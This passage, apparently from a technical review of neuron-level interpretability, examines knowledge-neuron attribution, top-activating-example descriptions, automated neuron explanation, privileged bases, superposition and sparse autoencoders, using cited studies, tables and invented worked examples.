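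In LLaMA3-8b, 77 percent of facts fell below the consistency threshold under all three attribution methods tested, including Dai's, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores were also low. Under Dai's method, even the facts in LLaMA3-8b that counted as consistent averaged only 0.16. Dai's procedure would hide this inconsistency because it keeps only the neurons that paraphrases share.

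Chen and colleagues then tried to erase the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b by setting the neurons' weights to zero. The first three columns of scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Neurons changed | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one prompt | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any paraphrase | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
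| Those with high, steady scores across paraphrases | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one prompt hardly affected its paraphrases. Erasing every neuron found for any paraphrase affected them more but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues infer that for most facts the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select which neurons become active. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of the current query's knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little.

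The result in the last row partly counters the critics' argument. Choosing neurons that matter consistently across paraphrases, as Dai's second stage was meant to do, gave the best balance. But a score of 0.34 on the original prompt means even this selection usually failed to erase the fact.

### The same neurons for every fact

Another problem is that attribution can select the same neurons for unrelated facts. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied Dai's method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was a city, a planet or a chemical symbol. If the top neurons stored particular facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt. Zeroing the top 20 neurons also raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average.

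Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general and that attention supplies the facts. The increase in probability after zeroing is hard to reconcile with the formula, since zeroing a single neuron with a positive exact score should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The test covers only one layer of a small model from 2019. Balogh leaves open whether the explanation applies to BERT, where it is not an obvious fit because facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

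### Neurons for entities

The most favourable recent evidence concerns neurons for people and places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for a single feed-forward neuron that responds to an entity whatever the prompt asks about it. Their prompts vary the attribute of the same entity, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai's paraphrases reword the same fact.

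They ranked neurons by activation, as Dai's unsuccessful baseline did, but first measured how many standard deviations each activation was from the neuron's own average on 399 generic prompts. This prevents a neuron that is always highly active from coming top of every ranking. The score is essentially *m*²/*s*, where *m* is the mean of these standardised values over the prompts about an entity and *s* is their standard deviation. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with a mean of 4 and a deviation of 0.5 scores 32. The ranking therefore favours a steady response over a strong but variable one.

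For 99 percent of 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers, far from the upper layers where Dai's neurons were concentrated. Yona and colleagues tested each neuron in two ways:

- They multiplied its activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3 on the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.
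- They replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron at that position. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the correct answer was in its top five for 63.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron.

This is much stronger evidence for single neurons than a 29 percent drop in one probability, but the test conditions favored a positive result. Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, and multiplying an activation by −3 can push it outside its normal range. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

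The published list of neurons also suggests that some respond partly to a word. The method reads the activation at the last token of a name, and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same top neuron, as do "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". But most misspellings of Obama's name and several translations of "Paris" led to the same neuron as the usual form, so the exact spelling can't fully explain the match.

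Activating Obama's neuron makes many facts about him available, so the neuron seems to identify the subject, and later computation must supply the particular answer. The neuron therefore does not contain a fact in Dai's sense.

### Several routes to one answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied that later computation in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They asked which layers have to process the name "Angela Merkel" before the model can give her mother tongue. They passed the name's vector through only a few layers and filled the others with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers.

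For most facts, the model needed several layers, often not adjacent, to produce the answer, and at least one other set of layers could also produce it. If a model has such alternatives, removing a few neurons from one set may lower the answer's probability without changing the answer, as in the BERT experiments. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that an edit can succeed at any stage the answer has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored, which would explain the result of Hase and colleagues. The method Hochman and colleagues use works on whole layers, so it cannot identify the neurons involved.

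Researchers still use Dai et al.'s attribution method as a practical tool. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias and then strengthens them. This can work even if the neurons don't store anything, as long as changing them has the desired effect.

To test the claim about storage, researchers need a model in which they already know where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that judging one localisation method by the locations found by another is circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. Its testbed fixes which weights will hold certain knowledge before the model is trained on the data. Running Dai's method on such a model would show how often the highest-scoring neurons are the ones that hold the fact. Even a good result would not show whether ordinary training, which imposes no such restriction,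 also confines a fact to a few neurons.

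## Tests of whether top-activating text explains a neuron

Girshick and colleagues inferred that a neuron detects a property P when the image regions that activate it most share P. Geva and colleagues' annotators used the same reasoning with text to label 160 neurons. This inference can fail in several ways. The top examples may share P only in the dataset that the researcher searched. P may be missing from text that activates the neuron moderately. The neuron may also respond to other properties. And P may have little to do with the neuron's effect on the model's output.

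### A neuron with a misleading top 20

One hypothetical neuron can illustrate all of these failures. Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens of newspaper text through a model, and the neuron is active on 3,600 of them. The last column gives the average rise in the model's loss when the researcher sets the neuron to zero.

| Token | Positions | Average activation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
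| Name of a month in a football report | 100 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Name of a month in other text | 1,500 | 4 | 0.05 |
| "may" as a verb | 2,000 | 2 | 0.02 |

The top 20 examples all come from football reports, so the researcher labels the neuron "dates of football matches", but this label fits less than 3 percent of the positions where the neuron is active. In a collection of novels without football, the top 20 might all come from letters and diaries, which would suggest a different label, and neither list would include the verb.

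The label also leaves out the text where the neuron has most of its effect. Summed over all positions, the rise in loss is 1 for the football reports, 75 for months in other text and 40 for the verb. The top 20 therefore come from a group that accounts for less than 1 percent of the total effect. The effect there may be small because the model already predicts the next word in a match report with confidence.

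### The same neurons in four datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same input search on four datasets. BERT puts a special marker in front of every sentence, and they used the last layer's vector at that marker to represent the sentence. A neuron in their study is one of this vector's 768 entries. The datasets contained about 625,000 sentences in total. The top examples for neuron 221 looked consistent within each dataset but different between them:

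| Dataset | Sentences | Printed top examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

The fourth dataset was a random sample of Wikipedia.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones. A pattern had to appear in at least three sentences.

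| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The last row is the control that Geva and colleagues' study lacks. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets, so a single reader's label is weak evidence. But the gap between 80 and 14 percent shows that the top examples have more in common than random sentences do.

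Across the four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average may be based on a small number of neurons. They report annotating 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate datasets also add up to 25, which suggests that 25 is the number of sentence sets. They also don't report how many patterns they would find in four separate samples from one dataset, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the change of dataset.

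They propose three causes:

- **The datasets differ.** A linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from, so each search covers a different part of the space of possible sentences.
- **Similar sentences have similar vectors.** If one question about a song activates a neuron strongly, questions like it will too. The list then looks coherent even if the neuron encodes something else.
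- **Annotators see patterns that aren't there.** The number of patterns per set ranged from about 0.6 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

To test the second cause, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top examples are to each other with how similar they are to their nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two distributions overlapped by an average of 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference fits their explanation, but such small overlaps hardly justify their conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from clusters of similar sentences.

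Unusual sentences also take up many places in the rankings. Among the Quora questions, the 1 percent farthest from the others fill 48 percent of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the patterns still changed between datasets after the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent.

To test the whole activation range, they also divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each fifth. In a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so some neurons have a stable relation to some words, but most of the relations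 found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

This objection applies only partly to Geva and colleagues, because they searched their model's training text, which came from Wikipedia. A label from that search can be correct for Wikipedia even if it fails on novels. The BERT study also examined a different kind of unit, taken from a single vector for each sentence, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally.

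Changing the dataset can also change how strongly the top examples activate a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten examples between two datasets and found that in 62 percent of cases, every example from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. Some of the disagreement between datasets may therefore be a difference between strong and moderate activations.

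### How much of the effect comes from the top

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a neuron's strongest activations contribute to its effect. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, and counted each channel (the whole map of one filter) as a neuron. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for each of 50,000 validation images. Then they ranked the images by the channel's average activation and added up the absolute changes, starting with the highest-ranked image.

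| Highest-ranked images | Share of all images | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

One widely used description method looks only at the top 15 images, which are so few that they account for only about a quarter of 1 percent of the effect. Each of them has, on average, almost nine times the effect of a typical image, so Oikarinen and Weng go too far in describing the effect as spread "quite evenly" over all inputs.

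The measure may also exaggerate the importance of weak activations. It adds up absolute values, so small changes on thousands of images count in full, even if half of them raise the loss and half lower it. The result also comes from a vision network, and a language neuron's effect could be more or less concentrated. Measuring that would require the same experiment on text.

One of the channels, neuron 136, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who saw only its top 15 images would take it for a pure snow detector. It is polysemantic, like the unit for dog faces and dots that Girshick and colleagues had found, but here only one of the two meanings appears in the top images. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, but to different species at different levels.

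Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. With invented weights, neuron 136 might be 3 × snow + 1 × dog, where "snow" and "dog" stand for the probability that each is in the image. The predicted activation would be 2.8 for a snowy slope with probabilities of 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for a dog, and 0.9 for a dog indoors with probabilities of 0 and 0.9. To score a description, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

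### Letting a model write and score the description

Human annotators cannot read top examples for every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the reading and the checking. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the text excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
2. Give some of them to a language model, the *explainer*, together with the activations, and ask for a short description.
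3. Give the description to a second model, the *simulator*, along with excerpts the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 6 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the simulator missed one of the two active tokens. The score therefore depends mostly on the strongest activations.

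Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL and to simulate each neuron's activations from its description. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text because it only describes a correlation.

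Oikarinen and Weng object to using the same model as both explainer and simulator. If the model makes the same mistake about a concept in both roles, a wrong description can score well.

### Errors behind the high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions from 2023 that had scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the description.

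Neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fit their descriptions (the precision), and 50 percent of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description (the recall). The F₁ score averaged 0.56, compared with zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions.

One neuron's description was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron was active on 1959 and not on 2003. It was also active in a sentence about redesigning a website. Another neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

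Such descriptions can score above 0.8 because the original score came from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1 percent of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the error is about 0.5 percent.

The same sampling can miss false negatives. For the invented month neuron, five random excerpts of 20 tokens have a 70 percent chance of including none of the 3,500 active tokens outside football reports. The description "dates of football matches" could then get a nearly perfect score.

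Huang and colleagues' test counts any activation above zero, so a neuron that responds strongly to years and faintly to many other words gets a low recall even if the faint responses hardly matter. The test also gives a rare colour word like "magenta" as much weight as "pink", so it does not measure how often the description would be wrong in ordinary text. Their finding that F₁ had almost no correlation with the original score (−0.1) is less striking because all 300 original scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

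Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks. Anyone testing the descriptions has to settle such cases before counting errors.

### Swapping the described neurons

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. In an example of their method, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but some neurons are set to the values they have when the input is "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should output 2001 instead of 2024.

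They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and locations. For each task, they swapped a growing share of the neurons in a layer, in one of three orders: by how well a matching description had scored, at random, or by how strongly the neuron's activation separated relevant from irrelevant tokens. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones, though neurons for numbers were a partial exception. The third order did far better on all the tasks, and in the first layer its top 20 percent of neurons produced 80 percent of the effect.

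The ranking by activation had an advantage because Huang and colleagues computed it on the test inputs. Still, it shows that a fairly small part of a layer can have most of the effect and that the descriptions mostly failed to identify this part. Someone who wanted to edit how the model handles verb tense could have chosen neurons at random with about the same result as choosing them by their descriptions.

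They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way, though such neurons may still exist. Lakretz and colleagues found two LSTM units that each had a large effect on verb agreement, but they did so by ablating every unit on the task, not by selecting units from a written description.

### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the procedure and applied it to all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. They work at the research organisation Transluce. Their main change was to write many descriptions for each neuron and keep the best. For a neuron in the last layer, the excerpts included the English word "OBTAIN" and text in Russian and Italian, and five of the candidates scored as follows:

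| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, mostly technical | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |

A method that writes only one description could easily have produced one of the last three. For the published database, Choi and colleagues sampled 25 candidates each time from a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained on successful descriptions. They also trained a small simulator, which kept the cost to about 5 cents per neuron.

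Neurons in this model can have negative activations, so Choi and colleagues described the lowest values separately from the highest. One neuron's strongest positive examples include mentions of the east coast and the eastern Sierra, while its strongest negative ones are about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

They compared the descriptions with human ones on 100 random neurons. One of the researchers, chosen for scoring highest among four experts, wrote the human descriptions and could see each one's score and revise it.

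| Simulator used for scoring | Written by the model | Written by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with written instructions | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The model's descriptions did better than the expert's with both simulators, but the model had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert made about three. The small simulator was also trained on descriptions by a similar explainer, so it may have favoured that explainer's style. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and it shows a smaller lead for the model.

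The table also shows that a description's score depends on the simulator, since the same descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with the other. Comparing these scores with the average of 0.151 for the 2023 descriptions would be misleading, because the simulators, neurons and texts all differ.

The new scores still mainly reflect the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues chose the best candidate description by scoring each one on 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones. They acknowledge that the descriptions do not cover a neuron's whole range, and that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. They also report that some neurons labelled "bible" were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest that such neurons may serve several concepts at once.

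### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a polysemantic neuron more than one description. One language model reads the top-activating text and lists everything that might explain the activations. A second breaks this list into single conditions, and a clustering program groups those with similar meanings. For each group, another model writes a description, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it. Scores levelled off after about five rounds.

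| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers in each model. In every layer, revision raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10. But both versions split the neuron into concepts, so this comparison measures the effect of revision, not of splitting.

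The number of concepts also depends on how finely the second model divides the list and how readily the clustering program merges similar items, so it is not a direct count of a neuron's meanings. For example, a program could count "months in letters" and "months in news" as one concept or two.

Liu and colleagues start from text with high activations, so their method can separate concepts that appear together near the top of the ranking. It would probably not find the verb "may" in the invented example or the dogs in neuron 136, because both appear only further down.

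### Descriptions that start from the weights

A search for top-activating text can only find what its dataset contains, while a model's weights don't depend on that dataset. Geva and colleagues had already read a neuron's value vector as a ranking of words. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) extends this to neurons whose weights mix several concepts. Its method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that favour or suppress a small set of words.

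The measure they use is *kurtosis*. Let *z* be the list of scores that a vector gives to the words in the vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Kurt(*z*) = average of ((*z*ⱼ − μ)/σ)⁴ over all words *j*

If one word in 100 has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is 98. If half the words have a score of 1 and half have −1, the kurtosis is 1. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons already known to encode one concept had much higher kurtosis than most neurons in the same layers.

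For a weight vector **w**, ROTATE finds a rotated vector **v** that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(*z*)) + 1 − cos(**w**, **v**)

where *z* now contains the word scores of **v**. The first term rewards a few outstanding words, and the rest penalises moving away from the original weights. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The method then hides the words that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments. Each resulting vector is called a *vocabulary channel*.

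Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels on 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that did not, and the channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more on average. In the Llama layers, 71 and 58 percent of channels passed, and in the Gemma layers, 46 and 47 percent did. The rates were between 33 and 49 percent for a baseline built from features that a second network had learned from the model's activations.

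This is a lenient test, since a description can pass even if many matching sentences don't activate the neuron. More than half of the channels in Gemma still failed it. But when Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron, the combined descriptions won direct comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions optimised on top-activating text using Choi and colleagues' method.

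ROTATE finds its channels without running any text through the model. But the language model that wrote the descriptions in these tests was given each channel's top-activating examples from a sample of two million tokens, as well as its top 50 words. The comparison therefore supports combining weights with activations, but doesn't show that weights alone are enough.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used weights to find neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding text. The method applies to the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six attention heads there spread their attention over many earlier tokens and depend only weakly on what those tokens are. Their combined contribution to neuron *j* is therefore roughly a weighted sum,

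Σᵢ posᵢ × contribution(*j*, *x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i* and posᵢ is the share of attention that the position receives. The contributions follow almost entirely from the weights. The exception is the number by which each head divides its attention scores so that they add up to 1. Gibson found that this number is fairly stable from one text to another, so he took it from a single "calibration text".

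The formula gives every token in the vocabulary a score for every neuron. Suppose 100 tokens share the attention equally. Four are British spellings that contribute 5 each, one is an American spelling that contributes −4, and the rest contribute nothing. The result is (20 − 4)/100 = 0.16, a slight push upwards. Gibson kept the neurons with large scores for at least 20 tokens and found that many of them appear to track a recognisable property of the context.

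For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "colour", "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and the lowest include "color", "favor", "mom" and "Texas". An input search on American newspapers could miss half of this contrast. Researchers can read the contrast from the weights even if the neuron was never active on the calibration text.

The scores cover only what these six heads contribute, so they do not determine whether the neuron becomes active at a given position. Gibson also has to name the neuron by reading a list, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their top ten words. He labels it "Commonwealth vs American English", but the top tokens include "Dublin" and the euro sign, and Ireland is not in the Commonwealth. "Non-American English" may be a better label. Running Irish and Canadian texts through the model would help decide between the two labels.

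## Neurons compared with other directions as units

Input search needs a number to rank inputs by, and a neuron's activation is only one possible choice. Let **a**(*x*) be the vector of all activations in a layer for an input *x*, and let **v** be any vector of the same length. The product

**v** · **a**(*x*) = *v*₁*a*₁(*x*) + *v*₂*a*₂(*x*) + …

measures how strongly the layer is active in the direction **v**, and a researcher can rank a dataset by it. A neuron is the special case in which one entry of **v** is 1 and all the others are 0. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 such directions and infinitely many others, so there should be a reason for looking only at neurons.

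In the invented example below, two neurons respond to six texts. The last column uses the direction (1, −1).

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Law 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Law 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Medicine 1 | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Medicine 2 | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Medicine 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The texts alternate between law and medicine when ranked by neuron A. Ranking by neuron B is slightly better but still puts a law text above a medical one. The difference A − B separates the topics perfectly, but someone inspecting one neuron at a time would miss it.

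### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised this objection early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Two of them, Erhan and Fergus, had helped develop the methods they were questioning. The group studied a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For some units in each network, they found the held-out images with the highest activation. Then they replaced the unit with a random vector **v** and found the images with the highest **v** · **a**(*x*).

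The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. For example, one unit responded to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, not the individual units.

They judged the images by eye and printed only a few rows for each network, without counting how many units or directions had a recognisable theme. Their figures therefore show that random directions can have coherent top images, but not how often they do. Bolukbasi and colleagues later made such a count for BERT and found that annotators agreed there was a pattern about as often for random combinations of neurons as for single neurons.

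One of their explanations, that a list can look coherent just because similar inputs have similar vectors, applies to every direction and not only to neurons. If **v** has length 1, then for any two inputs *x* and *x*′

|**v** · **a**(*x*) − **v** · **a**(*x*′)| ≤ ‖**a**(*x*) − **a**(*x*′)‖.

Two inputs with similar activation vectors therefore get similar scores whatever the direction.

### Detectors lost in a rotation

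Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the claim with labelled images instead of the viewer's judgement. Their dataset marks which parts of each image show any of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. They scored each unit as follows:

1. Set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all image positions.
2. Mark the positions above the threshold.
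3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked positions share with the concept by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit is above its threshold at 1,000 positions, a concept covers 2,000, and they share 300. The ratio is 300/2,700, or 0.11. The bar is low, since the unit would have passed with only 116 shared positions, when 88 percent of the positions where it is above its threshold would lie outside the concept.

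Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, but the distances between activation vectors stayed the same. The number of different concepts that individual units detected fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was almost the same, at 51.7 and 51.9 percent. The match between units and concepts therefore depends on the particular axes.

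Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher. They suspect that batch normalisation helps a network rotate its axes as it learns.

These results are compatible with those of Szegedy and colleagues, who asked whether the few highest-ranked images look alike, whereas Bau and colleagues asked whether high activations coincide with a labelled concept across the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images consistently contain heads. Over the full dataset, however, it overlaps with heads less than the best single unit does, which the top images alone would not reveal.

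However, *Network Dissection*, like the method of Dalvi and colleagues, can only find labelled concepts, so a direction that follows something else counts as a failure. Both studies also compared units with random directions, and units can be better than those but still worse than well-chosen directions, such as A − B in the example.

Single units also matter for what a network does. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a layer of 512 units in a scene classifier. When they removed the 20 most important units for each kind of scene, the network's accuracy at telling that scene from others fell to 53 percent on average, where chance is 50 percent. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. They did not remove 20 chosen directions for comparison, so fewer directions might have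 had the same effect.

### Why a network might prefer its own axes

A rotation makes no difference to a purely linear computation, but a rectifier acts on each neuron separately. It turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, so training may affect them differently from other directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term *privileged basis* for such axes.

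Feed-forward hidden units have a privileged basis, and so do LSTM cells, because the gates multiply each cell separately. There is less reason to expect one for the dimensions of a transformer layer's output, which comes from a matrix multiplication that isn't followed by a function acting on each dimension separately. This may partly explain why random combinations of neurons did as well as single neurons in the BERT study, which used these output dimensions as its neurons.

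### Superposition

Even in a privileged basis, a model may have too few neurons to give each feature its own. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical form. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), features are more plausibly patterns across many neurons than single neurons, because a model has to encode more features than it has dimensions, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis.

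The invented example below stores three features in two neurons. The last column is the dot product with (0.7, 0.7), the direction for cooking.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Cooking direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cooking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| A month in a football report | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Neuron A responds to months and cooking, and neuron B to football and cooking. Both are polysemantic because there are three features and only two neurons. A later layer can still detect cooking by checking whether the last column exceeds 0.8, unless months and football occur together. The value is then 1.4, and the layer wrongly detects cooking. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

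The hypothesis predicts that some neurons will have mixed meanings, but not necessarily all, since a common or important feature could have its own neuron. A mixed neuron also doesn't prove superposition. In the example with law and medicine, there are as many neurons as topics, and the neurons are mixed only because the useful direction doesn't line up with an axis.

### Learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder

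If features are directions that don't coincide with neurons, a researcher has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, while the model itself stays fixed. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the computation for an activation vector **h** as

**z** = *f*(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *g*(*W*_d**z** + **b**_d)

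The vector **z** has many more entries than **h**, and each entry is the activation of one learned feature. In a typical SAE, *f* is the rectifier and *g* leaves its input unchanged, so the reconstruction **ĥ** is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*_d plus a constant. Training makes **ĥ** as close as possible to **h** while keeping most entries of **z** at zero, for instance by minimising

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *z*ₖ

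The second term explains why the SAE finds the cooking direction. The SAE can reproduce the activations (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 times the month direction plus 0.7 times the football direction, which makes the second term 1.4λ. With a separate direction for cooking, it can reproduce them with one active feature, which reduces the term to about λ.

The same term can also produce misleading features. If months and football often occur together, the penalty for the vector (1, 1) is 2λ with two features but only 1.4λ with one unit-length feature that points between them. The SAE may then learn a feature for "months in football reports", even if the model handles the two separately. Learned features therefore depend partly on the penalty and the training text.

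Geva and colleagues describe a feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values, and an SAE has the same structure, with encoder rows as keys and decoder columns as values. But a feed-forward layer learns its keys and values to predict text, while an SAE learns them to reconstruct activations, and the analysis misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers usually name an SAE feature by the inputs that activate it most, so they still use input search, but apply it to features instead of neurons.

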